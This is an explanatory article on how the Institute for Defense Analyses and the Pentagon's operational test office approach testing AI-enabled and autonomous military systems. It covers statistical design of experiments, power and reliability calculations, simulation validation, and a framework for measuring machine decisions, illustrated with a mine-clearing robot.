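# Institute for Defense Analyses research on testing AI-enabled and autonomous military systems

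## What is the Institute for Defense Analyses, and what does it do in military testing?

The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) is a private nonprofit corporation in Alexandria, Virginia, that does research for the US government, much of it for the Pentagon. Some of its staff plan and observe trials of weapons and other military equipment, analyze the results and report to the officials who oversee testing. Since the mid-2010s, some of these researchers have studied AI-enabled military systems, in which software uses information about its surroundings to make or inform decisions. Engineers who have tested an aircraft at two speeds can use aerodynamics to predict how it will behave between them, but they have no comparable theory for a drone that picks its own route. Much of IDA's work on AI-enabled systems examines how testers can deal with this problem.

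### A research center and its sponsors

IDA runs three federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), a type of institution that dates back to the Second World War. A government agency pays for each center and a contractor operates it. This arrangement frees the center from many federal restrictions on pay and hiring. In *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a Congressional Research Service report, Gallo (2026) counts 41 of them under 12 agencies. Most are laboratories, but ten are study and analysis centers, which produce advice.

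An agency may set up an FFRDC only for a long-term need that neither its own staff nor ordinary contractors could meet as effectively. The center gets unusual access to government and supplier data, including proprietary data. In return, it must avoid conflicts of interest, disclose its affairs to the agency and not use its access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts. This access matters a good deal in weapons testing, where a radar maker, for example, would be unlikely to give its failure data to a consultant who also sold radars.

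IDA's 2018 leaflet *What Is an FFRDC?* lists the sponsors of IDA's centers. The Center for Communications and Computing serves the National Security Agency. The Science and Technology Policy Institute serves the White House science office and the National Science Foundation. The Systems and Analyses Center, which does the testing work, serves the Office of the Secretary of Defense. That center dates from 1956, and in fiscal year 2021 it had 303 defense projects, 498 staff-years of technical work and $174.7 million in defense obligations, according to *Defense Research Centers*, a 2022 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. The average project therefore took less than two staff-years. Each project has its own line in the contract, so two IDA papers on the same subject can have different funders.

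IDA has no product to sell and, by its own account, no business outside its research centers, so its analysts gain nothing when a particular missile passes its tests. However, they depend on the offices that order their studies. The Pentagon awarded the center's contract without competition, and Gallo lists noncompetitive awards and the quality of agency oversight among the issues that concern Congress.

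### DOT&E and the Operational Evaluation Division

The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is a civilian whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent; the abbreviation also stands for the office. Congress defined the post in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*. The Director sets policy for operational testing, reviews all of it across the department, makes recommendations on its budget and may take a view straight to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval. The Director and staff are independent of the officials responsible for buying weapons. (The primary sponsor of IDA's Systems and Analyses Center, in GAO's 2022 profile, was one of those very officials, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment. DOT&E ordered its own tasks from the center.)

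The armed services' test agencies run the trials. For a program under DOT&E's oversight, the trials may not start until DOT&E has approved the plan in writing, as the Defense Acquisition University explains in *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*. The oversight list held 265 programs in fiscal year 2024, and DOT&E had 89 authorized civilian positions in May 2025, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). With roughly three programs for every civilian position, DOT&E bought much of its analysis from outside. It spent a large part of its money on contracts with IDA, MITRE (another operator of federal research centers) and others, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*.

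IDA's Operational Evaluation Division did this work. The division has nearly 200 researchers, including physicists, engineers, statisticians and psychologists, according to IDA's web page *Operational Evaluation Division*. They develop test concepts, observe trials aboard ships, submarines and aircraft, analyze the data and write reports for senior officials. IDA sometimes worked very closely with DOT&E. Jonathan Bell, a deputy director at IDA, helped manage a portfolio of Army and Marine Corps programs for DOT&E and served as a technical adviser in DOT&E's offices in 2015 and 2023, according to his IDA biography. IDA also ran the repository that held DOT&E's test data.

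This describes the arrangement up to mid-2025, when the Pentagon cut DOT&E's staff and sent IDA a notice ending all its tasks for the office, according to CBS News (*Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*). The division still exists, and IDA announced a new director for it in *Breeana Anderson Named Director, Operational Evaluation Division* (2026).

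### Developmental and operational testing

The Pentagon tests equipment in two ways, and IDA works on both. Developmental testing is meant to find faults and check a system against its specifications while engineers are still building it. Operational testing checks whether the system works in its missions when representative users operate it under realistic combat conditions.

In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) split the mission of a minefield-clearing robot into picking a path, deciding which objects are mines, and disarming them. The robot could do the first two by itself and wait for a soldier's order before disarming anything.

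In developmental testing, engineers might bury inert mines and harmless scrap at known places and depths in a prepared lane. They would vary the soil and the type of mine, count the mines the robot finds and the scrap it mistakes for mines, and compare both counts with what the contract requires. If the robot missed plastic mines in wet ground, they would look for the cause, which might be a sensor that returned no usable signal or software that dismissed a good one. They would then fix the fault and run the lane again.

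In the operational test, a platoon of ordinary combat engineers with ordinary training would use the robot to open a lane through the mines for vehicles waiting behind them. Testers playing the enemy would lay the mines where a real enemy would, and the platoon would have to work through smoke and radio jamming. The robot would be judged on whether the vehicles got through on time and undamaged. A robot that met its full specification could still fail, for instance because it raised so many alarms that the soldiers stopped believing it, or because they checked each alarm by hand and lost the hour the robot was supposed to save.

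Porter and colleagues point out that testers can't learn how a system would do alone from a test in which a human steps in, or whether an operator could step in successfully from a test without a human. If commanders might use the robot both with and without supervision, testers need both kinds of trial.

The two standards can also disagree in the other direction, as they did for the Virginia-class submarine. DOT&E (2014) reported that the boat missed some of its classified performance thresholds and fell short of the required level in some mission areas. DOT&E still rated it effective and suitable, because it did at least as well as the older Los Angeles class in every mission area and was harder to detect. The comparison matters because a fleet commander has to choose between the new boat and the old one, and the thresholds alone would have been misleading for that choice, though one could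 object that this approach excuses the builder for missing the requirements. It also depends on having an older system to compare against, which a new kind of machine may not have.

Congress keeps the two kinds of testing apart. Under Title 10 the Director may advise officials on developmental testing but may not take responsibility for it. The sense of this is plain enough: an office that had helped to repair the robot would later have to grade its own repairs. Developmental testing has a separate overseer in the Pentagon's research and engineering office. IDA has supported that overseer since a 2009 law re-established the post, according to the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering's *Institute for Defense Analyses*. ("Department of War" is a secondary name of the Department of Defense, under an executive order.)

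Both kinds of testing have long relied on assumptions about the people who use the equipment. In *Operational Testing of Systems with Autonomy*, Wojton, Porter and colleagues (2019) compare the machine with a recruit. An army does not test whether an 18-year-old can walk on sand, snow and asphalt, because someone that age presumably can, having a general way of walking and years of practice. Testers cannot assume as much about an autonomous machine, so they have to collect evidence for abilities they used to take for granted in a soldier.

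### Frozen, retrained and still learning

It is not always obvious which systems need this extra evidence. Porter and colleagues recount that the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's AI office, once asked acquisition programs to identify themselves if they involved AI. No program responded, though the center's own count was several hundred. The researchers say budgets or politics may have contributed, but they also blame disagreements over definitions. They chose a deliberately broad definition that covers anything that makes decisions from information about its environment, within the limits of a specific task. This includes pressure mines, which they acknowledge can be tested without new methods.

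A narrower group, learning-enabled systems, gets its behavior from data. For a tester it matters a great deal when the learning stops.

A *frozen* system stops learning before it reaches the troops. The developer trains the robot's mine detector on recorded sensor data and then fixes its parameters, so the software tested is the same software used in the field. The test results can still go out of date, since an enemy may start using a new mine casing. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) warn in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in identical ways, possibly at the same moment across a whole force.

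Other systems learn *in batches*. The robots send back data from the field, and engineers use it to retrain the detector and release a new version every few months. The detector doesn't change between releases, so testers have a fixed version to examine and a deadline for examining it. This fits existing practice fairly well, because the services' test agencies already test upgrades that materially change a fielded system's performance. But retraining on desert mines might make the robot worse at finding mines in mud, so testers have to repeat earlier trials to check that it can still do what it did before, a practice called regression testing.

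A system that keeps changing in use offers no such pause. If two identical robots work for a season, one in sand and the other in clay, they will end up behaving differently from each other and from the machine that passed the test. Sparrow and colleagues write that it is hard even to predict what states a system might reach if it modifies itself after fielding. People call all of these "learning systems", but a testing method that suits a frozen system may be useless for one that keeps learning in the field.

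### The papers and who paid for them

IDA's writing on these problems consists of separate papers and briefings by overlapping groups of researchers. The Pentagon's office for developmental testing sponsored the 2018 paper, according to the paper's notice. Both contacts listed on the 2020 roadmap belong to the Operational Evaluation Division, but according to its notice, the roadmap was produced under a separate contract, under a task for cross-divisional statistics and IDA's Data Science Working Group. Sparrow and colleagues also draw on a 2016 paper by Tate and others but don't mention who paid for it. IDA's catalogue page for the 2019 briefing lists no sponsor. The entries from 2022 on come from the Test Science Research Document Library, a catalogue of IDA's statistical and testing work, which also lists no sponsors.

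| Date | Authors and document | Sponsor | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Tate and colleagues | Not listed | Arguments for a system's dependability that use all available evidence |
| June 2018 | Sparrow and colleagues | Office of the Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense for Developmental Test and Evaluation | Ways to assess the quality of machine decisions |
| March 2019 | Wojton and colleagues | Not listed | Executive overview of a framework for operational testing |
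| May 2020 | Porter and colleagues | IDA task C9082, cross-divisional statistics | Roadmap for testing system effectiveness |
| 2022 | Fealing, *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* | Not listed | Trial of a trust questionnaire outside the military |
| 2023 | Vickers and colleagues, *AI + Autonomy T&E in DoD* | Not listed | Common vocabulary and the difficulties of operational tests |
| 2023 | Wilkins and colleagues, *A Team-Centric Metric Framework* | Not listed | Measures for teams of humans and machines |
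| 2024 | Razin and colleagues, *Developing AI Trust* | Not listed | Working definitions of trust and trustworthiness |
| 2024 | Miller and colleagues, *Operational T&E of AI-Supported Data Integration, Fusion, and Analysis Systems* | Not listed | A notional test concept for AI that combines data |

None of this is Pentagon policy. The 2018 and 2020 documents both carry notices that their views should not be taken as the official position of the Department of Defense or the sponsor. IDA staff help draft official guidance on developmental testing, so an idea from a paper may become a rule, but it has official standing only once the responsible office issues it. The researchers also do not always agree. Sparrow and colleagues doubt that traditional statistical test design can guarantee adequate coverage of a complex autonomous system's possible states. Two years later, Porter and colleagues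 wanted to change test strategy so that testers could keep using those statistical methods.

*Trustworthy Autonomy*, by Porter and colleagues, is the fullest of the early documents and is organized around six challenges. Standard test designs assume that testers are varying the conditions that drive the system's behavior, but nobody can be sure of that with a black box. Testers must also judge whether the system's decisions were appropriate, and the usual measures of effectiveness, such as the probability of a hit, are not enough for that. To diagnose a decision, they need a record of at least what information the system received, and preferably of how the system used it. Realistic trials give the best evidence, but they can be dangerous when the system makes its own choices. Systems also fight alongside people and other systems, and these interactions can produce behavior that no one designed.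 Finally, enemies will look for ways to exploit the system, by hacking it or by learning how to fool it.

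## How do testers choose trials and draw conclusions from a limited number of them?

Every trial on a test range uses resources, such as a missile, a day of usable weather or a platoon's time, so testers have to decide beforehand which conditions to try and how often to try each. Their main tool is design of experiments, the statistical method of choosing which combinations of test factors to run. IDA wrote in a 2015 issue of its *Research Notes* that the method helps testers judge how much testing is enough and which of the possible operating conditions to test. IDA's statisticians have used it on torpedoes, guns and missiles, and the work on AI starts from the same methods.

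### From a question to a list of runs

Suppose the testers of the mine-clearing robot want to know what affects how well it finds mines. They first choose what to measure, called the *response*, such as the distance at which the robot first detects a mine. Next they list the test factors that might affect the response: soil moisture, burial depth, the robot's speed, the amount of scrap in the ground and the light. For each factor they choose a few *levels*, such as shallow, medium and deep for burial depth. A *run* is one trial at one combination of levels.

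Five factors at three levels each give 243 combinations (3⁵). At ten runs a day, trying each once would take about five working weeks. Testers could save time by changing one factor at a time, but then they might miss that speed matters only on wet ground.

A *factorial design* varies all the factors together. If the testers use only the lowest and highest levels of each of the five factors, there are 32 combinations, and every run helps estimate the effect of every factor. Sixteen runs are in wet soil and sixteen in dry, and the same 32 runs also divide evenly into deep and shallow, or fast and slow. The testers can halve the number of runs to 16. They write −1 for a low level and +1 for a high one, and in each run they set the fifth factor to the product of the other four. They then can't separate, for example, the effect of light from the joint effect of the other four factors, so they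 have to assume that joint effects of three or more factors are negligible.

The *statistical model* is the equation they will fit to the results:

y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β₅x₅ + β₁₂x₁x₂ + … + β₄₅x₄x₅ + ε

Here y is the response, the x's are the factor levels, the β's are the unknown effects and ε is noise. The model has 16 unknowns: a baseline, five effects of single factors and ten effects of pairs of factors. Sixteen runs are just enough to estimate them, with none left for measuring the noise. If the robot might do best at a middle speed, the testers need a third level and a squared term for each factor, which makes 21 unknowns.

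| Design for five factors | Runs | What testers can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination, three levels | 243 | Curves and all joint effects |
| Every combination, two levels | 32 | All joint effects, no curves |
| Half of the two-level combinations | 16 | Effects of single factors and pairs, no curves |
| Optimal design, three levels | At least 21; perhaps 30 | Effects of single factors and pairs, and curves |

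An *optimal design* is a set of runs that a computer picks to suit a given model and budget. *Optimal Design Generation and Power Evaluation in R* (Morgan-Wall and Khoury, 2021) describes how skpr, their open-source IDA software, does this. The user lists every permitted combination of test conditions. The software draws a random set of the required size, then swaps runs in and out for as long as the swaps improve a score. It repeats this search from different random sets, 20 times by default, and keeps the best result. For a *D-optimal* design, the score is the determinant of X′X, where X is a table with a row for each run and a column for each term of the model. A larger determinant means less joint uncertainty about the effects. An *I-optimal* design minimizes the average uncertainty of the model's predictions.

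Such a design is optimal only for the model the testers specified. Morgan-Wall and Khoury show two eight-run designs for three factors, both with a perfect D score. One uses all eight combinations. The other uses four combinations twice each, and in every run the third factor has the opposite sign to the product of the first two, so testers could not separate its effect from the combined effect of the other two. Testers can avoid this problem with only a small drop in the chance of detecting effects. In another of their examples, with six factors and 12 runs, a design that kept single-factor effects separate from the effects of pairs had a 94.5% chance of detecting most of the factors, compared with 96.9% for the D-optimal design.

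The *Power Analysis Tutorial*, from a 2016 IDA workshop, covers how to plan, run and analyze trials. It gives three principles for running them: randomize, block and replicate. Testers randomize the order of the runs so that they don't mistake the ground drying out over a week for an effect of speed. They block by grouping runs that share a nuisance factor, such as the day or the crew, and allowing for the grouping in the analysis. They replicate some runs to see how much the response varies when nothing they control has changed.

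DOT&E has applied designed experiments to large programs. Its 2016 briefing, *The Value of Rigorous Statistical and Analytical Techniques in Test & Evaluation*, gives the plan for the F-35 fighter's operational test as an example. Testers used the experiments to cover the conditions of each mission and to compare the F-35 with the older A-10 at supporting ground troops.

### How many runs are enough?

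*Power* is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. Morgan-Wall and Khoury illustrate it with a coffee-brewing experiment that varies temperature, roast and brewing time. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and assume, among other things, that going from the lowest to the highest temperature changes the response by twice the standard deviation of the noise. With 12 runs, the power is 82% for temperature, 46% for roast and 27% for a curve in the effect of brewing time. Raising the power above 80% for every effect takes about 40 runs.

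So one design has many power figures, and a planner who quotes only the one for temperature makes an inadequate test look adequate. The *Power Analysis Tutorial* warns about the number of figures and adds that different software packages give different estimates for seemingly similar conditions. In 2013, DOT&E sent *Best Practices for Assessing the Statistical Adequacy of Experimental Designs* to the heads of five military test organizations to correct misunderstandings about how it wanted them to use power. A test with good power can still be wasted. A 2017 paper by Johnson and colleagues in the Test Science Research Document Library describes planners who reduce the size of a test by designing it around an irrelevant objective, and so get the right answer to the wrong question.

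Pass/fail outcomes need far more runs than measurements do. As an illustration, suppose the robot finds 90% of mines in dry soil, and the testers want to be able to notice if it finds only 70% in wet soil. They accept a 5% two-sided error and want 80% power. The usual normal approximation gives the number of mines they need in each kind of soil:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.3)]² ÷ (0.9 − 0.7)² ≈ 62

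The 0.8 and 0.2 are the average rates of success and failure, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for the chosen error rate and power. The test needs 124 mines in all. To detect a drop from 90% to 80%, the testers would need 199 in each soil. With a factorial design, they can bury half of the 124 mines deep and half shallow, and learn about depth without burying any more.

Suppose the robot completes 59 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were 5%, the chance of such a run would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. To say the same about a rate of 1%, they need 299 trials without a failure, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. When there are no failures, the upper limit on the rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. If the robot fails once, the testers need 93 trials in total, instead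 of 59, to support the 5% limit with the same confidence.

This calculation gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. The robot that passed 59 trials might fail once in 25 missions or once in 25,000, and testers can't tell which from those trials. DOT&E raised a similar problem in its 2016 briefing, in discussing the reliability of the Littoral Combat Ship. It said that classical methods cannot estimate a failure rate when nobody has seen a failure. The Navy wanted an 80% chance that the ship's core systems would get through a 30-day mission without a failure. Those systems included networks, sensors, communications and the gun, and DOT&E noted that there was no universally accepted classical way to combine data from such different parts.

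### Getting more out of pass/fail trials

Testers can learn more from each trial by measuring more than whether it passed or failed. STAT COE, a Pentagon center that advises on test statistics, recommends avoiding pass/fail responses where possible because they carry relatively little information (*Dealing with Categorical Data Part 2 of 3*, 2014). In IDA's work on naval gunfire, Ashwell, Lillard and Khoury replaced hit-or-miss data with the time it took to kill the target, according to their 2018 abstract in the Test Science Research Document Library. When a target survives, analysts can still use the trial by recording that the time was longer than the engagement, which statisticians call a censored observation. The researchers say this let them draw conclusions and suggest changes to the Navy's tactics where other methods had fallen short.

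But a robot that classifies an object as a mine is either right or wrong, so testers of AI tend to return to pass/fail data. They would then usually fit a *logistic regression*, which adds up the effects of the factors on the log-odds of success. Power is hard to calculate for such a model. IDA researchers first developed an approximation that used the formulas for ordinary measurements, but testers can now use skpr to simulate the whole test instead. The user enters the success rates expected under each condition, and the software generates simulated results for the planned runs and analyzes them as an analyst would analyze the real ones. It repeats this thousands of times and estimates power from how often the analysis detects the effect.

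A power calculation can show that a planned test is too small. In an example from Morgan-Wall and Khoury, a test has two factors at two levels and 48 runs, and the user wants to detect a change in the success rate from 50% to 80%. Even with a generous 20% false-alarm rate, the power is only about 31%. Part of the reason can be reconstructed from the assumed effects, which amount to a success rate of 94% in one of the four combinations and 50% in each of the others. If each combination gets 12 runs, the best one will have 12 successes out of 12 in nearly half of all such tests, and a logistic regression can't produce a finite estimate from a perfect score. Morgan-Wall and Khoury switched to a version of the regression with the Firth correction, which can handle perfect scores. The power rose to about 66% with no extra runs, and they checked that the false-alarm rate stayed within 20%. They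 still judged the power too low and said the user would have to add runs or simplify the model.

Designing a test specifically for pass/fail outcomes is difficult because how much testers learn from a trial depends on the success rate, which is what they are trying to find out. They learn little from a trial that is almost certain to succeed. Yang, Mandal and Majumdar (2011), in *Optimal Designs for 2^k Factorial Experiments with Binary Response*, therefore study designs that are optimal for one particular guess at the effects, and others that average over a range of guesses. At IDA, Medlin, Miller and Adams (2022), in *Design of Experiments for Generalized Linear Models*, presented tools for generating and evaluating designs of this kind. Adams then compared their power with that of ordinary D-optimal designs, which treat the response as a normally distributed measurement. The ordinary designs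 generally had higher power, even though he analyzed the results with logistic regression, according to his 2023 abstract in the Test Science Research Document Library. This is possible because D-optimality concerns the joint uncertainty of all the effects, while power concerns one hypothesis at a time. The result is convenient for test planners because the ordinary design doesn't require a guess at the effects.

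Morgan-Wall still maintains skpr, and the package page lists a version from May 2026 (*Design of Experiments Suite* (2026)). Its power figures are only as accurate as the user's estimates of the expected effects, which the simulation can't check.

### Simulated trials

Testers use simulations for conditions that are too dangerous or too expensive to stage. Yi, Miller and Avery (2021), in *Space-Filling Designs for Modeling & Simulation Validation*, a paper IDA wrote for DOT&E, explain why designs for live trials are poorly suited to simulations. Live trials are noisy, so testers put most of their runs at the extremes of each factor, where an effect is easiest to detect, and assume a simple relationship between the factor and the result in between. A simulation may have dozens of inputs, little or no noise, and sharp local changes in output that runs at the extremes would miss. Repeating a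 run adds no information if the simulation always returns the same output for the same input.

A grid, which runs every combination of input levels, is inefficient when only some of the inputs matter. Yi and colleagues consider a simulation with ten inputs at three levels each, which takes 59,049 runs. If only five inputs matter, 243 runs would have covered them, and the other 99.6% added almost nothing. They recommend *space-filling designs*, which spread the runs through the whole range of conditions. In a Latin hypercube with 100 runs, the planner divides the range of each input into 100 slices and puts exactly one run in every slice. Whichever inputs turn out to matter, the runs take 100 different values along each of them. Yi and colleagues prefer a version that also keeps the runs as far apart as possible. They recommend other designs for simulations that have categories, such as types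 of mine, or impossible combinations of inputs.

Their rule of thumb is at least ten runs for each input, so at least 100 for the ten-input simulation, and more if the response is likely to be complicated. They then fit a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that passes through the simulated results and gives a range of uncertainty for the conditions between them. These methods assume a simulation with little randomness. For a very noisy one, the researchers would use a classical design or combine it with a space-filling one. The uncertainty ranges also depend on an assumption about how smoothly the response changes. That might be a problem with a robot whose software switches abruptly from going around an object to driving over it, because a smooth curve between two simulated points could hide the switch. The Department of Defense's *MS TE Guidebook* (2025), its current guidance on testing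 with simulations, covers both classical and space-filling designs.

When the simulated outcome is a success or a failure, even a well-spread design needs many runs. Miller and Duffy (2024), whose abstract is in the Test Science Research Document Library, were dissatisfied with the existing guidance on how many to use. They propose that analysts choose the number based on the margin of error they can tolerate, at least when the aim is to describe the simulation's overall behavior. For example, in the simplest case of estimating a single success rate near 50%, a margin of ten percentage points either way requires 97 independent runs at 95% confidence, and a margin of five points requires 385. Doing this many runs doesn't show that the simulation is accurate, because a wrong simulation can also give a precise estimate.

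To find that out, testers have to compare it with live trials, and they may have few of those. DOT&E's 2016 briefing describes a Navy simulation of ships defending themselves against cruise missiles, which had four live events to check it against. The analysts proposed a regression on measures such as the range at which the ship first detects a missile:

detection range = β₀ + β₁(live or simulated) + β₂(type of missile) + β₃(live or simulated × type of missile) + ε

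If β₁ is clearly different from zero, the simulated ship detects missiles at different ranges from the real one. If β₃ is clearly different from zero, the size of that gap depends on the missile. Four live events give the comparison little statistical power, so it would reliably detect only a large gap, and a finding of "no significant difference" would be weak evidence that the simulation is accurate.

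At IDA, Metts and Miller (2023) developed a test for comparing live and simulated pass/fail outcomes and applied it to torpedoes. They fitted one logistic regression to live results and another to results from a Navy simulation facility, then computed a single statistic for the difference between the two. In the standard form of such a *Wald test*, analysts weigh the differences between the two sets of effects by their uncertainty. They have to assume that the logistic model fits both sets of data and that there are enough live shots for stable estimates, and a handful of torpedo shots may be too few. Yi and colleagues add that a validation holds only for the simulation's intended use and the range of conditions the testers examined.

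### Stopping early and using earlier results

The calculations so far fix the number of trials in advance. In *sequential testing*, the testers check the results as they come in and stop once they have enough evidence to decide. Suppose they want to decide whether the robot's success rate is 70% or 90%, with a 5% chance of wrongly choosing 90% and a 20% chance of wrongly choosing 70%. A test of fixed size needs about 26 trials. In the standard sequential version, the testers keep a score, adding 0.25 for each success and subtracting 1.10 for each failure. They stop and choose 90% if the score reaches 2.77, or 70% if it falls to −1.56. The test would end after 12 trials if the robot succeeded in all of them, or after two if it failed both.

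The method began in ballistics testing for the US military and is now widely used in other fields. IDA published a review of it in 2020 and a case study on operational testing in 2022. In the case study's abstract in the Test Science Research Document Library, Medlin and colleagues say that the Pentagon underuses the method and that wider use may save money and test time, but the abstract gives no figure for the savings. The testers have to set the stopping rule beforehand, because someone who stops whenever the results look good will approve too many bad systems. Stopping early can also leave some conditions untested. Twelve successes in dry sand might be enough to judge a system's performance there, but they wouldn't show how it performs in clay.

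Armor testers use a related approach to estimate how the chance that a projectile penetrates the armor depends on its speed. In many of these *sensitivity experiments*, they choose the next speed based on whether the last shot penetrated, which concentrates the shots around the speeds where the outcome is uncertain. IDA's *Tutorial on Sensitivity Testing in Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2016) compares eight such designs by simulation.

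Testers can also work in stages, with each stage building on the runs before it. In an example from Morgan-Wall and Khoury, testers use 12 runs to screen six factors, then decide to estimate the interaction between every pair of factors as well. A fresh design would need at least 22 more runs. If they use skpr to include the first 12 runs in the new design, ten more can be enough. Simulation runs can also be added in stages. Planners normally have to choose the number of runs in a space-filling design at the start, but Flowers and Haman (2024) reviewed designs that let testers add runs in small batches.

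*Bayesian* planning also uses evidence from outside the test. The analyst assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the test, then updates those probabilities with the results. In the earlier example of a clean record, suppose the analyst initially treats every failure rate as equally likely. After 58 trials without a failure, the probability that the rate is below 5% passes 95%. If the robot had already completed 20 trials without a failure during development, and the analyst counted them in full, 38 more without a failure would be enough.

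IDA has promoted these methods for reliability testing. In a 2023 case study, Medlin reports that they allow smaller tests and give more precise estimates of reliability. In 2024, a group at IDA built a planning tool that can use earlier test results, reliability models and expert judgment. In the illustration, the old trials save 20 new ones only if the robot was as likely to fail in development as it is now. If soldiers have since taken over the driving from engineers, or the developer has replaced the software, the analyst has to give the old trials less weight, and deciding how much less is largely a matter of judgment.

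### What changes when the system is AI

All these calculations assume that every trial tests the same system. Torpedoes from the same production line are similar enough to meet that assumption. But if the developer retrains the robot's mine detector after the first 30 of its 59 clean trials, the testers have only 29 trials of the new version, and the ceiling on its failure rate is almost 10% instead of 5%. If the software learns during the test, they may have only one trial of each version.

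The trials also have to be independent, and testers can easily overestimate how many independent trials a test contains. Morgan-Wall and Khoury give an example of 12 runs in four groups of three, where one factor stays the same throughout each group, as soil moisture might throughout a day. If the analyst treats the runs as independent, the power to detect that factor's effect is 87%. If the analyst allows for differences between the groups, the power falls to 20%, because the test contains only four independent trials of that factor. The power for a second factor, which changes within the groups, barely changes. They assume that the groups differ from one another about as much as single runs do, and note that in practice the groups often differ much more.

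Correlation between trials can also weaken the evidence from a record without failures. As a rough illustration, suppose a system completes 60 trials without a failure, ten a day for six days, and outcomes on the same day have a correlation of 0.5. The 60 trials then provide about as much information as 11 independent ones, and the upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 24%. AI adds ways for outcomes to be correlated, since robots with identical software may all fail in the same way, as Sparrow and colleagues warned.

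Finally, testers have to vary the factors that cause the system to succeed or fail. For a torpedo, they know most of these factors from physics and long experience. But a trained mine detector may have learned to respond to freshly dug earth, which testers leave behind every time they bury a mine. They could vary moisture, depth and speed in a flawless design, estimate each effect precisely, and still be wrong about how well the detector finds a mine that has been buried for a year.

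## What should be measured when a machine makes the decision?

Once testers have chosen a good set of runs, they have to decide what to record in each one. For a torpedo, it may be enough to record whether it hit. But if the mine-clearing robot opens its lane two hours late, testers can't tell from the delay alone whether the robot started at the wrong end of the field, mistook scrap for mines or steered badly along a sensible path. Porter and colleagues therefore divide a machine's decisions into three types and choose measures for each.

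### Goals, perceptions and actions

The division comes from a 1972 theory of problem solving by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two pioneers of AI research. In their account, a problem solver starts in one state, wants to reach another, and gets there by applying procedures that change the state. Waiting counts as a procedure, since the situation may change in the meantime. Problem solvers keep track of only some aspects of the situation. A pilot, for example, attends to altitude, airspeed and angle of attack, but ignores how fast the Earth is turning.

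Such a problem solver needs a goal, a picture of the current situation and a way of choosing what to do next. In Porter and colleagues' terms, *executive autonomy* is a machine's freedom to set goals, including intermediate goals, and limits on how to reach them. The robot uses it when it decides to clear the northern edge of the field first. *Perceptual autonomy* is the freedom to decide what the situation is, such as classifying an object as a mine. *Procedural autonomy* is the freedom to choose the next action, such as steering around the mine.

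Porter and colleagues warn against ranking the types of autonomy by risk or complexity. A machine that mistakes a friend for a target can do as much harm as one that picks the wrong goal, though people tend to worry most about machines that set their own goals. A pressure mine has perceptual autonomy because it determines whether something heavy enough has stepped on it. Most machine learning in 2020 had no executive autonomy because the designers chose the goals.

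A machine can do something very complicated without setting intermediate goals. One example in the roadmap is OpenAI Five, which played the team video game Dota 2. A system that learns only from whether it wins may just choose one action after another. Testers then have to watch a great many whole games. If a system instead sets itself a goal, such as taking the northern outpost, testers can check separately whether the outpost was worth taking and whether the system took it.

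### Autonomy belongs to a task

Porter and colleagues define autonomy for a particular task, not for the whole machine. The mine-clearing robot chooses its own path but needs a soldier's order to disarm a mine. It is "partially autonomous", but a tester couldn't tell from that label what to measure.

Porter and colleagues have a similar complaint about DoD Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, which separates autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by the degree of human supervision. Under the version they discuss, the same weapon can change category when its operator changes its mode. The larger problem is that commanders need test results to know how far to trust a weapon in different conditions, and until they know that, they can't sensibly decide how much supervision it needs. A test plan based on the intended use would assume a level of supervision before the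 tests that should inform it. Porter and colleagues therefore want testers to define autonomy by what a system can do rather than what its users should let it do.

That seems right for testing, but the directive is meant to reduce the chance that a weapon attacks an unintended target, and supervision matters for that. Testers still have to take the directive into account. Sparrow and colleagues explain that before formal development of a covered weapon began, senior officials had to ensure that plans existed to test it under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action. A tester might use the directive to find out what approvals a weapon needs, and the roadmap's definition to decide what to record.

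To apply that definition, testers break each mission into tasks and sub-tasks, more finely early in development than later. For each task, they identify which decisions the machine makes, define an appropriate decision and choose a measure. They then look for test factors. Some factors change what the right decision is, such as whether the object is a mine or a tin can, and people who clear mines can identify these. Others, such as wet soil, make the right decision harder to reach, and testers need people who know the robot to identify those. Testers will find some factors only through experiments.

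Applied to the robot, the scheme might produce a list like this:

| Task | Decision | Type | What testers could record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking a path | Which part of the field to clear first | Executive | Usable lane opened every ten minutes; experts' opinion of the choice |
| Picking a path | Where the obstacles are | Perceptual | The robot's map, compared with a survey |
| Picking a path | How to steer | Procedural | Time taken and distance from the chosen path |
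| Identifying objects | Mine or scrap | Perceptual | The robot's labels, compared with a record of what testers buried |
| Disarming | Whether to go ahead | None, because a soldier decides | The soldier's decision and how long it took |

Porter and colleagues suggest starting from how humans are certified to make the same decision, then adding tests for whatever the examiner takes for granted. A driving examiner assumes that a 16-year-old can tell a truck from a shadow and wants to stay alive, but testers of a self-driving car have to check the equivalent of both. The Department of Defense (2025) now lists task-based certifications in its guidebook on developmental testing of autonomous systems.

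### Judging the choice of goals

The roadmap defines an appropriate decision as one that advances the full set of goals relevant to the mission. Whether a decision is appropriate is hardest to judge for executive decisions. A machine can choose a good goal and still fail the mission because it carries out the plan badly or has bad luck. The earliest choices may matter most, since they limit what the machine can do later, but so many other decisions follow them that testers would need a very large test to detect their effect on the final result.

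One remedy is to measure progress during the mission. Porter and colleagues compare this with American football, where a coach can judge plays much better from the yards each one gained than from the final score alone. Testers could record every ten minutes how many meters of usable lane the robot has opened.

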